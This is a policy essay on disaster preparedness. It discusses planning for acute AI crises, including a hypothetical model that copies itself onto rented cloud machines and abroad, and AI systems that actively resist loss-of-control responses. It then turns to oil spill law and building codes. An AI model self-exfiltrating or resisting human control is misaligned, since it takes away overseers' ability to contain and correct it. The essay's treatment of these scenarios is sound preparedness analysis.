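A government that accepts the case for response still has to choose what to buy, whom to train and which powers to seek. Governments usually predict which threats are most likely and most damaging, and prepare for those. This approach works poorly for AI. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. An unfamiliar AI risk could fall outside either limit because nobody knows how to estimate its timing or likelihood.

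In robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, analysts start with the plans, test each one against many possible futures, and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. Suppose a government can afford either a laboratory that identifies AI-designed pathogens or a duty office that can bring together any agencies and companies it needs. Of four possible crises, the laboratory would be excellent in one and useless in the other three, while the duty office would be moderately useful in all four. Officials would choose the laboratory if they knew that a pathogen was coming, but the duty office is the safer choice if they have no idea which crisis to expect.

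Capability-based planning applies this reasoning to every capability a government might need. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it for the Target Capabilities List of 2007, which planners derived from 15 disaster scenarios. Twelve of the 15 were related to terrorism, which skewed the list towards capabilities for dealing with terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues object that scenarios written in the mid-2000s kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

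Britain's National Capabilities Assessment of 2026 covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and, for the first time, included a "red team", a group whose job is to find weaknesses. The Cabinet Office led it, with support from the Government Office for Science. The national risk register treats AI as a long-running pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency, so Mengesha and colleagues regard the assessment as Britain's only current route to preparing for an acute AI crisis. Nobody has yet named a body to work out which capabilities such a crisis would require.

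Their method is meant to supply the missing list. It starts with four classes of scenario and varies each along three axes, with two possible values per axis.

| Scenario class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentrated or diffuse; tangible or intangible harm; with or without recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly improving AI systems) |
| Power concentration | Intended or unintended; legitimate or illegitimate use; autonomous or human-approved action |
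| AI and biology | Intended or unintended; legitimate or illegitimate use; concentrated or diffuse |
| AI and cyberattack | Intended or unintended; concentrated or diffuse; autonomous or human-approved action |

Three two-way choices give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each one. If several fit, they take the most severe. Spreading the scenarios out deliberately is meant to avoid FEMA's problem and let critics at least see which differences the planners considered.

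The paper gives the size of the library as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, although eight scenarios in each of four classes should make 32. Its appendix lists the axes but not the scenarios, so a reader cannot tell which combinations are missing.

The researchers identified 65 capabilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as *contain* applied to *computing power*. Raters judge each capability in each scenario using three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and two three-point scales.

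### One capability worked through

The paper does not print its individual ratings, so this example is invented. It concerns the capability to order cloud companies to switch off particular computers. In the scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto machines rented from two domestic companies. After 30 hours the developer realises what has happened and tells the government. After 72 hours the model has reached machines abroad.

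The rater first has to decide when a government would use the order. The order is needed from the start, but a well-meaning government would not know this until hour 30. It would then agree that it should act, and the order could still reach all the machines. The rater therefore judges the order as if the government issued it at hour 30.

| Criterion | What the rater decides | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|
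| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes |
| Effectiveness | 1 = no different from doing nothing; 3 = changes the course of the crisis | 2 |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes |
| Externalities | 1 = costs only money and effort; 3 = does harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk | 2 |
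| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without specific preparation? | No |

The order scores 2 for effectiveness because it would stop the known copies but might miss others, and 2 for externalities because other customers would lose their service. To judge whether the order is deployable, the rater looks ahead to the last moment before it becomes less effective or more harmful, say hour 48. A government with no legal power over cloud companies would have had 18 hours to find one, which is probably not enough, so it would need to have arranged the power beforehand.

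In a different scenario, thousands of people run the model on their own machines. An order to cloud companies could not reach them at any stage, so the rater would mark the capability as not applicable and leave the other criteria blank.

To turn the ratings into priorities, a government must choose a decision rule, and each rule reflects a different attitude to risk. The researchers also grade each scenario's severity from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (a threat to human existence). Suppose the escaped model rates 2, a global catastrophe.

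| Decision rule | What a capability needs in order to pass | Switch-off order |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 2 or less | Passes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of 2 or less | Fails |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 | Fails |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Passes |
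| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, severity of 3 | Fails |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. If the switch-off order passed the no-regret rule in 14 scenarios out of 28, it would score 0.5. The rules don't use the deployable rating, which shows whether a government can leave a capability until the day of the catastrophe or has to start work on it now.

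### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Under most of the rules, getting the relevant institutions to work and taking joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore begin with coordination before deciding how cautious to be. For example, it could name a lead agency for each type of crisis and check whether its contacts with AI developers and foreign regulators would work in an emergency.

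The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions fell to 0.04 and containing a model already in use rose to 0.32, the highest score. The fall makes practical sense because meetings seldom end an emergency, even though they help in almost all of them. The calculation probably used 28 scenarios, since the two scores would then correspond to one scenario and nine, and neither 29 nor 32 scenarios would produce both figures.

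All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can handle more of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.

None of this is strong evidence. The people who designed the method also supplied the ratings, and they describe the results as underpowered and the ranking as tentative. A full exercise would involve 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, each with several raters. The agreement between the rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every rule requires at least moderate effectiveness, and a capability that helps a little in every scenario will tend to do well under most of them. Even a complete matrix would show only what a government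 needs. A separate audit would be needed to find out what a particular government already has, and the method does not cover when to invest or act.

If a response needs 12 things to work, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the response has only a 28 per cent chance of success. Mengesha and colleagues treat the dependence on so many capabilities, 12 out of 13, as a reason to build them all, but it could equally be a reason to spend more on prevention.

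### When control cannot be regained

Some people doubt that it is worth planning how to respond to an AI system that humans have lost control of. If the system is much more capable than the people trying to stop it, they may have no chance, however well they have rehearsed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, blames this assumption for the shortage of research on response and cites the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as holding it.

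Gruetzemacher accepts part of the objection. Regaining control would be "extremely costly" after some losses of control and "impossible" after others, and response plans are useless in the impossible cases. But whether regaining control is possible depends partly on how machines and infrastructure are built, which people can change in advance. For example, engineers could design autonomous robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations could have manual shut-off switches that no software can override. These measures would not require people to outwit the system, and they might make regaining control extremely costly rather than impossible, in which case a response plan would be useful.

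For the recoverable cases, Gruetzemacher separates accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI system. If many AI systems interact in a harmful way that nobody intended, automatic circuit-breakers could interrupt them, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. If a system actively resists, officials would authorise measures against it and escalate them as needed. In the worst cases, these could include shutting down networks or electricity supplies. Such shutdowns would do enormous damage themselves, so Gruetzemacher proposes using them only when the AI system is causing harm on roughly the same scale. Stockpiles of food and medicine would reduce the harm from a shutdown and make leaders more willing to order one.

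This answer is reasonable in principle, but much of it is untested. Engineers would need a complete list of the ways control could be lost irrecoverably, and Gruetzemacher is unsure what organisation could manage the work. Nobody can be certain beforehand which side of the line a given case falls on. The framework also does not cover detection, although a manual switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. Gruetzemacher calls detection crucial and suggests in passing that catastrophic events may often be easier to detect than lesser ones, but Uuk and colleagues feared the reverse.

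The objection is right that response cannot replace prevention in the most extreme cases. It is much weaker against preparing for lesser ones, such as the escape of a model no smarter than those pursuing it. These lesser cases may also be more likely, if advocates of reaction are right that smaller accidents will come first.

### Preparing for the political opening

Wilkinson and colleagues focus mainly on what happens after the emergency. They think binding international rules on AI are nearly impossible at present, partly because of the rivalry between the United States and China. A crisis could briefly change this, so they want governments to have treaties drafted before one occurs. These treaties would be the international counterpart of the ready-made legislation Nam asked for.

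The main precedent cited is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed, all the major economies were suffering, and officials broadly understood how the trouble was spreading. Governments then agreed new international rules on how much capital banks must hold. WannaCry led to reforms within Britain but produced little international governance, because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

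A treaty written in advance has to suit a crisis whose details nobody knows. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend settling its core obligations early, leaving other parts as modules that negotiators can add or remove, and relying on existing bodies for enforcement. They point to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. The United States had led work on a full draft years before enough countries were willing to agree. The example supports having a draft ready, but it is weaker evidence about disasters, because no sudden disaster persuaded the countries to agree.

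Making rules quickly can also exclude people the rules will affect. After the financial crisis, poorer countries had little say in such rules because rich countries dominated the institutions where they were negotiated. People who arrive with a draft are likely to shape the result, whether or not they represent those who will live with it.

AI companies appear to see the value of preparing before harm occurs. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately planning for the public and political reaction to a catastrophic AI incident. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which summarises the report, the companies do not expect new regulation to pass under current conditions but want to influence the laws that American leaders consider after such an incident. Tom's Hardware's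 *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that OpenAI confirmed it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

Many of the insiders who spoke to Axios expected a major incident within six to twelve months. The public does not know their names or reasoning, and others in the security business are more sceptical. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, who called a prominent warning about AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

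The companies' plans could help legislators, since the companies know more than anyone about how their systems fail. But the companies also have an interest in limiting their own liability, and a legislature without its own draft may have to start from their plans. Public officials who want an alternative would need to commission it before an accident happens. Even a good draft won't contain the accident that prompts legislators to act, and it will help with the next one only if they pass it and someone implements it.

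## Oil spills: whether disasters lead to better rules and working plans

Nam chose oil spills as an example of a clearly visible harm. They are also a fair test of whether governments learn from disasters, because large spills in 1967, 1989 and 2010 each prompted new American rules, and the 1989 and 2010 spills showed how well the earlier rules worked.

### Learning from another country's spill

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly and lost about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. The British government had no plan for a spill of that size. Crews sprayed detergents that poisoned shore life, and military aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. The US federal government issued its first National Contingency Plan in 1968 to avoid the same confusion. The plan covered reporting, containing and cleaning up spills.

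By 1989 this had grown into a layered system. Fourteen federal agencies formed a National Response Team, regional teams kept more local plans up to date, and an on-scene coordinator chosen in advance, who on the coast was a Coast Guard officer, oversaw the response to each spill. The polluter normally cleaned up the spill and paid for it while the coordinator monitored the work. If the polluter did this badly, the coordinator could "federalise" the spill by taking over the cleanup with federal money.

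The plan was reactive because a disaster prompted it, but that disaster had happened to another country, so the United States gained some preparedness without suffering the loss. It had little chance to learn whether the plan would work for a very large spill until the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

### The Valdez plan and the night of the spill

Tankers loaded Alaskan crude at a terminal in the small town of Valdez. Seven oil companies owned the terminal's operator, the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company. Alaska, unlike many states, required the operator to have a spill plan. Alyeska's plan committed the company to directing the cleanup of tanker spills in Prince William Sound.

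In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989), Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, examined Alyeska's plan after the accident. He found 248 pages, about two-thirds of them maps and equipment lists, and two short scenarios, one for a spill of 4,000 barrels and one for 200,000 (a barrel is 42 gallons). State regulators had insisted on the larger scenario. Alyeska added that it thought such a spill "highly unlikely" and that the most likely size was 1,000 barrels.

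Experience seemed to support Alyeska, since tankers had crossed the sound more than 8,700 times in 12 years without a major disaster, according to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission's *Details about the Accident* (1990). The commission blamed this success for a general complacency. Congress's audit office, the GAO, similarly reports in *Adequacy of Preparation and Response Related to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989) that Alyeska had assembled people and equipment only for the most likely accident.

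Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the *Exxon Valdez* left the shipping lanes to avoid ice and struck Bligh Reef. The fullest early account of what followed is *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Skinner and Reilly, 1989), a report to the President from the Secretary of Transportation and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The table compares the report's chronology with the commitments in Alyeska's plan.

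| Time | What happened | What the plan called for |
|---|---|---|
| 00:04 | The ship runs aground | |
| 00:28 | The ship's report reaches the Coast Guard | Initial response at the ship within five hours |
| 03:23 | Coast Guard officers on board measure a loss of 5.8 million gallons | |
| 03:30 | Alyeska's only containment barge is at the dock, stripped for repairs | A barge ready to carry equipment to the ship |
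| 05:30 | About 10.1 million gallons are in the water, and no equipment has arrived | Floating barriers, called booms, around the ship |
| 12:30 | The barge arrives with two skimmers, 8,000 feet of boom and bladders that hold 2,000 gallons | |
| 18:00 | A helicopter makes the first trial drop of dispersant | Dispersant at work, probably within 9 to 17 hours |

Later estimates put the spill at 10.8 million gallons or slightly more. According to Clarke, about 35 hours passed before crews had a boom around the ship.

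Detection took 24 minutes and the oil's owner was known, so nearly all the delay was in the response. Even if the barge had met its five-hour target, almost all the oil that escaped would already have been in the water, so crews could only have limited its spread. Some think that crews could have contained the slick during the first two days, when the sea was calm, but Clarke doubts that any amount of boom would have held it.

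Alyeska's larger scenario had assumed good weather, with winds of five knots. The weather was good at first, but the dispersants were useless without waves to mix them into the oil. A trial finally worked when the wind rose on the third day, but that night the wind reached gale force and grounded the aircraft. Alyeska also had less than 4,000 gallons of dispersant at the terminal, and no aircraft to apply it, when it asked permission to spread 50,000.

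In the scenario, crews also recovered half the oil at sea. In the actual spill, skimmers, the machines that lift oil off water, worked at about 10 per cent of their designed rate once the oil had become about as thick as axle grease. Federal scientists later estimated that crews had recovered or disposed of about 14 per cent of the spill by all methods.

The response did succeed in removing the oil still aboard the ship, which might have capsized. By 4 April, salvage crews had pumped about 43 million gallons, 80 per cent of the cargo, into other tankers without spilling more. They had a suitable ship nearby and knew how to do the job, whereas nobody had ever recovered a spill of 10 million gallons from open water.

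Six contingency plans covered the Exxon Valdez spill, from the national plan down to Exxon's own. Exxon's and Alyeska's plans both assigned the cleanup, but neither mentioned the other. When Exxon took over on the second day, Alyeska should have told the state but didn't. The Coast Guard's local office had 34 people, and two more layers of command soon formed around it.

Mengesha's proposed registry is supposed to reveal these conflicts in advance, but at Valdez, exercises had already revealed one. According to a critique of an earlier drill, Alyeska's coordinator needed to be at the spill site, but on the night of the accident he did not go there.

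Much of what Alyeska lacked was available elsewhere. After the spill, Alaska ordered the company to be able to start containment within two hours, gave it 38 days to comply and threatened to close the terminal. The industry's experts outlined a much stronger system, modelled on one already in use at the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland. The spill gave the state enough political support to make the industry protect the harbour, although the industry learned little from it about how to do so.

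### How the 1990 Act works

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. A bill on spill liability had been pending before the accident, and officials had been so confident it would pass that they let the existing federal cleanup fund run down. The fund held $6.7 million of an authorised $35 million when the ship grounded. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, since the proposal was ready and the disaster led enough legislators to vote for it.

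The Act requires the owners of tankers and many oil facilities to plan for a "worst-case discharge" in bad weather. For a ship, this means losing its whole cargo, and for a facility such as a terminal or an offshore well, it means the largest foreseeable discharge. A ship loaded like the *Exxon Valdez* would need a plan for 53 million gallons, more than six times Alyeska's larger scenario. The owner has to secure the necessary crews and equipment, by contract or similar means, and name someone with authority to start the response. Regulators can hold drills without warning.

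An owner can meet this requirement without being able to clean up the spill described in the plan. Owners have to be able to remove a worst-case spill only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the Coast Guard capped the amount of equipment that a tanker owner must have under contract because not enough of it existed.

If a spill seriously threatens public health or welfare, the federal on-scene coordinator must now direct everyone's efforts, including the polluter's, instead of mainly monitoring them.

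Ship design was the most visible change. Most tankers of the time had a single hull, so a rock that pierced it reached the oil. New tankers must have two hulls with a space between them. According to the US National Academies, the Act barred large single-hull tankers from American waters after 2010 but gave some partly protected ships until 2015. The change therefore took up to 25 years.

The 1990 Act also dealt with companies that cannot or will not pay. Under the Clean Water Act, an owner who had not been wilfully negligent owed the government at most $150 per gross ton of ship. For the *Exxon Valdez* this came to $14.3 million. The 1990 Act raised the limit for large tankers to $1,200 per ton, or about $114 million for the same ship, and removed it for gross negligence or breaches of federal safety rules.

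If the polluter does not pay, or nobody can identify one, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can spend up to $1 billion on a single incident. The fund began with a tax of five cents a barrel on the oil industry. The tax resembles Shavell's tax on expected harm, except that careful and careless shippers pay the same rate. It provides money for victims but gives companies no reason to take care, so the Act relies on liability and regulation to encourage it.

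The fund made compensation less dependent on whether the polluter was willing and able to pay. Exxon had quickly accepted responsibility in 1989 and was rich enough to pay, but Skinner and Reilly thought existing law would have been inadequate if the ship's owner had been foreign, insolvent or impossible to find.

### What happened to tanker spills

ITOPF, a spill advisory body funded by the shipping industry, keeps the longest record. These worldwide figures come from its *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026), which counts spills of more than 700 tonnes as large.

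| Period | Medium spills (7–700 tonnes) | Large spills | Large spills per year | Oil lost (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 543 | 245 | 24.5 | 3,195,000 |
| 1980s | 360 | 94 | 9.4 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 281 | 77 | 7.7 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 149 | 32 | 3.2 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 45 | 18 | 1.8 | 164,000 |
| 2020–25 | 29 | 14 | 2.3 | 42,000 |

The biggest fall came before the 1990 Act, so the Act could not have caused it. Part of the fall reflects a drop in the oil trade during the recession of the early 1980s. Part may be due to international rules on tanker design that governments agreed in the 1970s, after the *Torrey Canyon* and other spills. If so, that part is still evidence of learning from disasters, though from earlier ones.

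The yearly counts are more informative than the decade figures. From 1980 to 1994, there were a little under ten large spills a year. The number then fell to about five a year in the second half of the 1990s and three in the 2000s, while the amount of oil shipped kept growing. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the Act, and the international double-hull rules that followed in 1992, took a few years to start working. The tonnage spilled is a less reliable measure because a few accidents dominate it. Two ships lost in 1991 account for more than a third of the total for the 1990s.

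Double hulls probably explain only a small part of the drop that began in 1995, since just 10 per cent of the world's tankers had them in 1994. In 1998 a National Academies committee ruled out double hulls as the cause of the decline in American waters between 1991 and 1995, because the first compulsory retirements of single-hull ships did not come until 1995. The committee credited owners' fear of the cost of a spill, stricter inspections by ports and by the companies that hire tankers, and the Act's liability provisions. This was expert judgement, and the committee admitted that its data could not show whether the ships had improved. But the committee's assessment suggests that higher liability worked faster than the new ship designs.

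Double hulls do seem to reduce spillage once a ship has an accident. Yip, Talley and Jin, in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, analysed individual accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008. They estimated that a double hull reduced the average size of a spill by 62 per cent for tankers and 20 per cent for barges. Double-hulled ships also tend to be newer and may have better crews and equipment, which could explain some of the difference. The estimate covers the size of spills and not the number of accidents, since a second hull does not prevent a ship from running aground.

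The double-hull rule also had a flaw that Congress might have caught with more preparation. Congress required double hulls while designers were still working to guidelines written for single hulls, and many designers left out the wall that divides a ship's cargo tanks lengthwise. The committee calculated that ships without this wall would spill about twice as much on average as double-hulled ships with it, and some could become unstable while loading. More than half of the smaller double-hulled tankers then in service lacked the wall.

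During these decades, satellite navigation also became common, ports improved their control of traffic, and later European spills led governments to retire old tankers sooner. These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of one American law.

### Fantasy documents

In Alaska, Clarke found that the town of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Clarke said the industry's own plans "read like fantasy documents", and the phrase became the central idea of Clarke's book *Mission Improbable* (1999). A fantasy document promises more than an organisation can deliver and is based on hope instead of experience. It cannot guide an emergency response, but it reassures regulators and the public that somebody is in control.

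People who write an unrealistic spill plan need not be lying. Clarke, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, explains that the oil industry's planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where cleanup can succeed, and applied them to large spills with little change. In its scenario, Alyeska had promised to recover 50 per cent of the oil, but Clarke says that no response on open water had ever recovered even 20 per cent.

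Any plan can look like a fantasy after it fails, so a fairer test is whether the planners had evidence beforehand that their measures would work on the scale they described. BP's plans for the Gulf of Mexico, which the federal government approved in 2009, are a good case for applying this test.

The Associated Press' *AP IMPACT* investigation found obvious errors in a 582-page regional plan and a 52-page plan for the Deepwater Horizon site. The errors included a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, several wrong telephone numbers, and walruses and sea otters listed among the animals to protect, though neither lives near the Gulf. Three other oil companies also had walruses in their Gulf plans, as Harper's *Save the Walruses* (2010) reported from a congressional hearing. Planners had apparently copied the animals from documents about the Arctic.

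Mistakes such as including walruses suggest that nobody had read the plans closely, but a plan with such mistakes could still work. The claims about capacity matter more. BP put its worst case for the well at 162,000 barrels a day, nearly three times the flow that later occurred, and said in the regional plan that it could recover almost 500,000 barrels a day. Federal scientists later estimated that skimmers collected about 3 per cent of the oil, which works out at less than 2,000 barrels a day.

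BP had therefore met the rule Congress made after the *Exxon Valdez* by naming a severe worst case and claiming it could respond. Regulators accepted the claim without testing it realistically. In Grist's *The 7 dumbest things in BP's spill response plan* (2010), the conservationist Rick Steiner complains of a more basic flaw, that the plan never discusses how to stop a deepwater blowout.

By Clarke's standard, the cleanup promises were a fantasy, but parts of the plan were realistic. BP and the government quickly brought thousands of boats and tens of thousands of workers to the Gulf, some through spill contractors that the industry had set up because of the 1990 Act. However, they had no ready way to close the well.

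### A well that nobody could close

The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP off Louisiana when it exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. On the seabed, about 5,000 feet down, the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that should seal a well in an emergency, had failed. Engineers first tried to close it with underwater robots. In early May they lowered a steel dome over the main leak, but it clogged with icy crystals of gas and water. In late May they pumped heavy mud into the well, an attempt known as the "top kill", but the flow pushed it back out. A tightly fitting cap stopped the oil on 15 July, after 87 days, and crews used a second well to seal the first permanently in September.

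Almost all of the 87 days was action time, because engineers had to design, build or adapt equipment while the oil was flowing. Once the final cap was on the well, they needed only three days to shut off the oil. A cap built and tested beforehand might have avoided much of the delay, though engineers would still have had to clear the damaged pipe and make sure closing the well would not burst it.

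One explanation is that Congress wrote its rules with a tanker in mind. The 1990 Act covered wells, but its approach suited ships better. A tanker holds a known amount of oil and stops leaking when it is empty, whereas a well may flow until somebody closes it, so the most useful equipment is whatever will close it. Neither the Act nor its regulations required companies to keep a cap ready for deep water. The limit on damages for an offshore well was $75 million on top of cleanup costs, less than the new limit for a ship like the *Exxon Valdez*. BP waived this limit, which would have been removed anyway when a court found the company grossly negligent in 2014.

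This explanation is incomplete, because there had been an earlier warning. In 1979 the Ixtoc I well blew out in Mexican waters of the Gulf. Its blowout preventer also failed, and oil flowed for nearly ten months, some of it reaching Texas. A government can learn from another country's disaster, but only if someone acts on the lesson. American officials had produced a national plan within two years of a British tanker accident, yet three decades after Ixtoc I nobody in the industry had a cap ready for a deep well.

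The reforms after 2010 dealt with wells directly. The Interior Department broke up its offshore agency, which had both regulated drilling and collected revenue from it. The department also required independent checks on important well equipment and made companies show that they had access to equipment to cap and contain a blowout before they could drill in deep water. Several of the largest oil companies set up a shared organisation to maintain this equipment, and in 2012 regulators made it lower a cap to the floor of the Gulf in a full-scale exercise.

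Some of these changes have proved less durable than the double-hull rule. Congress passed no drilling law comparable to the 1990 Act. The Interior Department issued a detailed rule on well control in 2016, relaxed parts of it in 2019 and tightened some again in 2023. An administration can weaken such a rule much faster than shipowners could reverse the switch to double hulls, which are built into their tankers. No comparable blowout in American waters has yet tested the stored caps.

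### Whether spills announce themselves

The fire on the Deepwater Horizon was obvious immediately, but it took much longer to establish how much oil was escaping. The Coast Guard initially saw no sign of a leak at the well. On 24 April officials estimated the flow at 1,000 barrels a day, and four days later they raised the estimate to 5,000, where it stayed for a month. Government scientists eventually concluded that the well had released about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 by the time it closed, so the public estimate for most of May was roughly a twelfth of the actual rate.

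The error mattered because the right remedy depended on the flow rate. During the top kill, a BP engineer wrote in a text message that the flow was too great, at more than 15,000 barrels a day, while the official figure was still 5,000. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by misleading it about the rate. Detection was quick but incomplete, and the people with the best information had a reason not to share it, since BP's fines would depend on how much oil had escaped.

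The size of the Deepwater Horizon spill remains in dispute. Scientists estimated it at 4.9 million barrels, while a court found in 2015 that 3.19 million had entered the Gulf. The lower figure is still more than twice the oil that ITOPF records from all tanker spills in the 2010s.

The Taylor Energy leak was much harder to see. In September 2004, Hurricane Ivan caused an underwater mudslide that toppled one of the company's platforms, about 11 miles off Louisiana, and buried its wells. The company and the Coast Guard knew that oil was leaking, but the public heard little about it until 2010, when environmental groups flying over the Gulf to look at BP's spill noticed another slick. Taylor Energy estimated the leak at a few gallons a day. A federal study in 2019 estimated it at 9 to 108 barrels a day, or roughly 400 to 4,500 gallons. That spring, more than 14 years after the hurricane, a Coast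 Guard contractor began to capture much of the oil.

People who could act knew about this harm, so it was not strictly unannounced. But they relied on the polluter's estimate of its size, and there were no pictures of oiled beaches to make anyone hurry.

Location also affects how much attention a spill attracts. The *Exxon Valdez* spill, which transformed American law, happened on a beautiful American coast. It was fairly large, but ranks only 36th on ITOPF's list of tanker spills by size. The *ABT Summer* lost seven times as much oil 700 nautical miles off Angola in 1991, but few people have heard of it. Nam is right that a spill like the *Exxon Valdez* is hard to miss, but many others are easy to miss or underestimate.

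### What each side can take from the spills

The record on tanker spills is a reasonable argument for reactive governance. Large spills became much rarer, rules written after disasters probably contributed, and society could bear the losses while it waited for ships to be replaced. The argument would be stronger if spills, adjusted for traffic, had fallen faster after 1990 in American waters than in similar waters not covered by the Oil Pollution Act. If they fell equally fast everywhere, better navigation and international rules would deserve more of the credit. Well blowouts support reactive governance less, because the industry had to learn the lesson of the 1979 Ixtoc I blowout again after Deepwater Horizon in 2010, at far greater cost.

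A ready-made cap might have saved months, which supports the case for preparedness. But Alyeska and BP both had approved plans, and those plans failed. The best answer to this objection is that neither company met UNDRR's standard for preparedness, because both had too few people and too little equipment tested under realistic conditions.

The next deepwater blowout will be the real test of the reforms made since 2010. If crews use stored equipment to close the well within two or three weeks, preparation will have worked, even though a disaster prompted it. To learn something sooner, regulators could publish the results of unannounced drills, including how long the equipment took to arrive and whether anyone had fixed the faults found in the previous drill.

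## Building codes: whether it pays to set standards before the disaster

Large oil spills are rare and differ from one another, so it is hard to tell what any single rule achieved. Building codes, the legal minimum standards for construction, provide clearer evidence. A hurricane or an earthquake hits thousands of buildings on the same day, and researchers can compare the damage to those built before and after the current rules took effect. Governments also use codes to try to prevent building collapses, Nam's other example of a visible harm.

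### Codes that began as reactions

On 10 March 1933, an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 near Long Beach, California, killed about 120 people and destroyed some 70 schools. It struck shortly before six in the evening, when the classrooms were empty. A month later California passed the Field Act, which required the state to approve the design of every new public school and inspectors to monitor its construction. A second law, the Riley Act, required most other new buildings to withstand a sideways force equal to roughly 2 per cent of their weight.

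No school built under the Field Act has collapsed in an earthquake. The lack of pupil deaths is weaker evidence that the Act worked, because most of California's largest later earthquakes also struck outside school hours. The Act did little for schools that were already standing, and districts kept using some of them until the 1970s.

Florida also adopted its statewide building code after a disaster. Hurricane Andrew hit the south of the state in August 1992. According to The Journalist's Resource, it destroyed 25,000 homes, damaged another 100,000 and put 11 insurance companies out of business. The storm also showed that builders had been using inadequate methods for decades. Florida responded with the 2001 Florida Building Code, which replaced all local codes with a single standard and, according to the International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story*, required licensed inspectors.

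Both codes were written in reaction to disasters, but each applied to a whole state. Florida towns that Hurricane Andrew had missed also had to follow the new code, although the strictest wind rules applied only in the south-eastern counties of Miami-Dade and Broward. Since 2000, American states and cities have also been able to adopt the International Codes, model rules that draw on disasters in many places. A town can therefore benefit from the lessons of disasters elsewhere, if someone can estimate which hazards it is likely to face.

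### Estimating an event that nobody remembers

For earthquakes, the estimate is a hazard curve, which gives the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. Geologists identify the faults that could affect the site and estimate how often each one produces earthquakes of different sizes. They use instruments, written records and trenches dug across faults, where soil layers show when the ground slipped. Engineers then use recordings from earthquakes around the world to estimate how hard each possible earthquake would shake the site.

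The last step is to add up the risk from each fault. Suppose a fault close to a town produces a large earthquake once in 1,000 years on average, and each one has an 80 per cent chance of shaking the town harder than a chosen level. This fault adds 0.0008 to the yearly chance of exceeding that level. A more distant fault produces a large earthquake every 200 years on average, each with a 20 per cent chance of exceeding the level, and adds 0.001. Minor faults add 0.0003. The total is 0.0021 a year, or about once in 475 years, an interval engineers call the return period. Repeating the sum for other levels of shaking gives the rest of the curve.

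A return period does not mean that events arrive on a schedule. If the return period is *T* years, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − 1/*T*. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is

*1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ*

| Return period | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 30 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 26% | 39% |
| 475 years | 0.2% | 6% | 10% |
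| 2,475 years | 0.04% | 1.2% | 2% |

Engineers chose return periods of 475 and 2,475 years because they correspond to a 10 per cent and a 2 per cent chance that earthquake shaking will exceed the design level in 50 years, a commonly assumed lifespan for a building.

The same formula shows why local experience is a poor guide. A town with 150 years of records has a 73 per cent chance of never having recorded its 475-year shaking. If towns wrote codes only after their own disasters, most would have no code when the disaster came.

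A hazard curve can also be wrong. The earthquake that killed 185 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, in February 2011 happened on a fault that nobody had mapped, and shook the city centre harder than the code assumed for ordinary buildings. But governments can start making rules without a hazard curve. California passed the Field Act more than 30 years before engineers worked out how to calculate such curves in the late 1960s.

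### Ways of writing the rule

The simplest codes are prescriptive, meaning they specify what to build. An American house code may require half-inch bolts, no more than six feet apart, to hold the frame to its foundation. An inspector can check this with a tape measure. But the rule may exclude a better design, and nobody knows exactly how much safety it provides.

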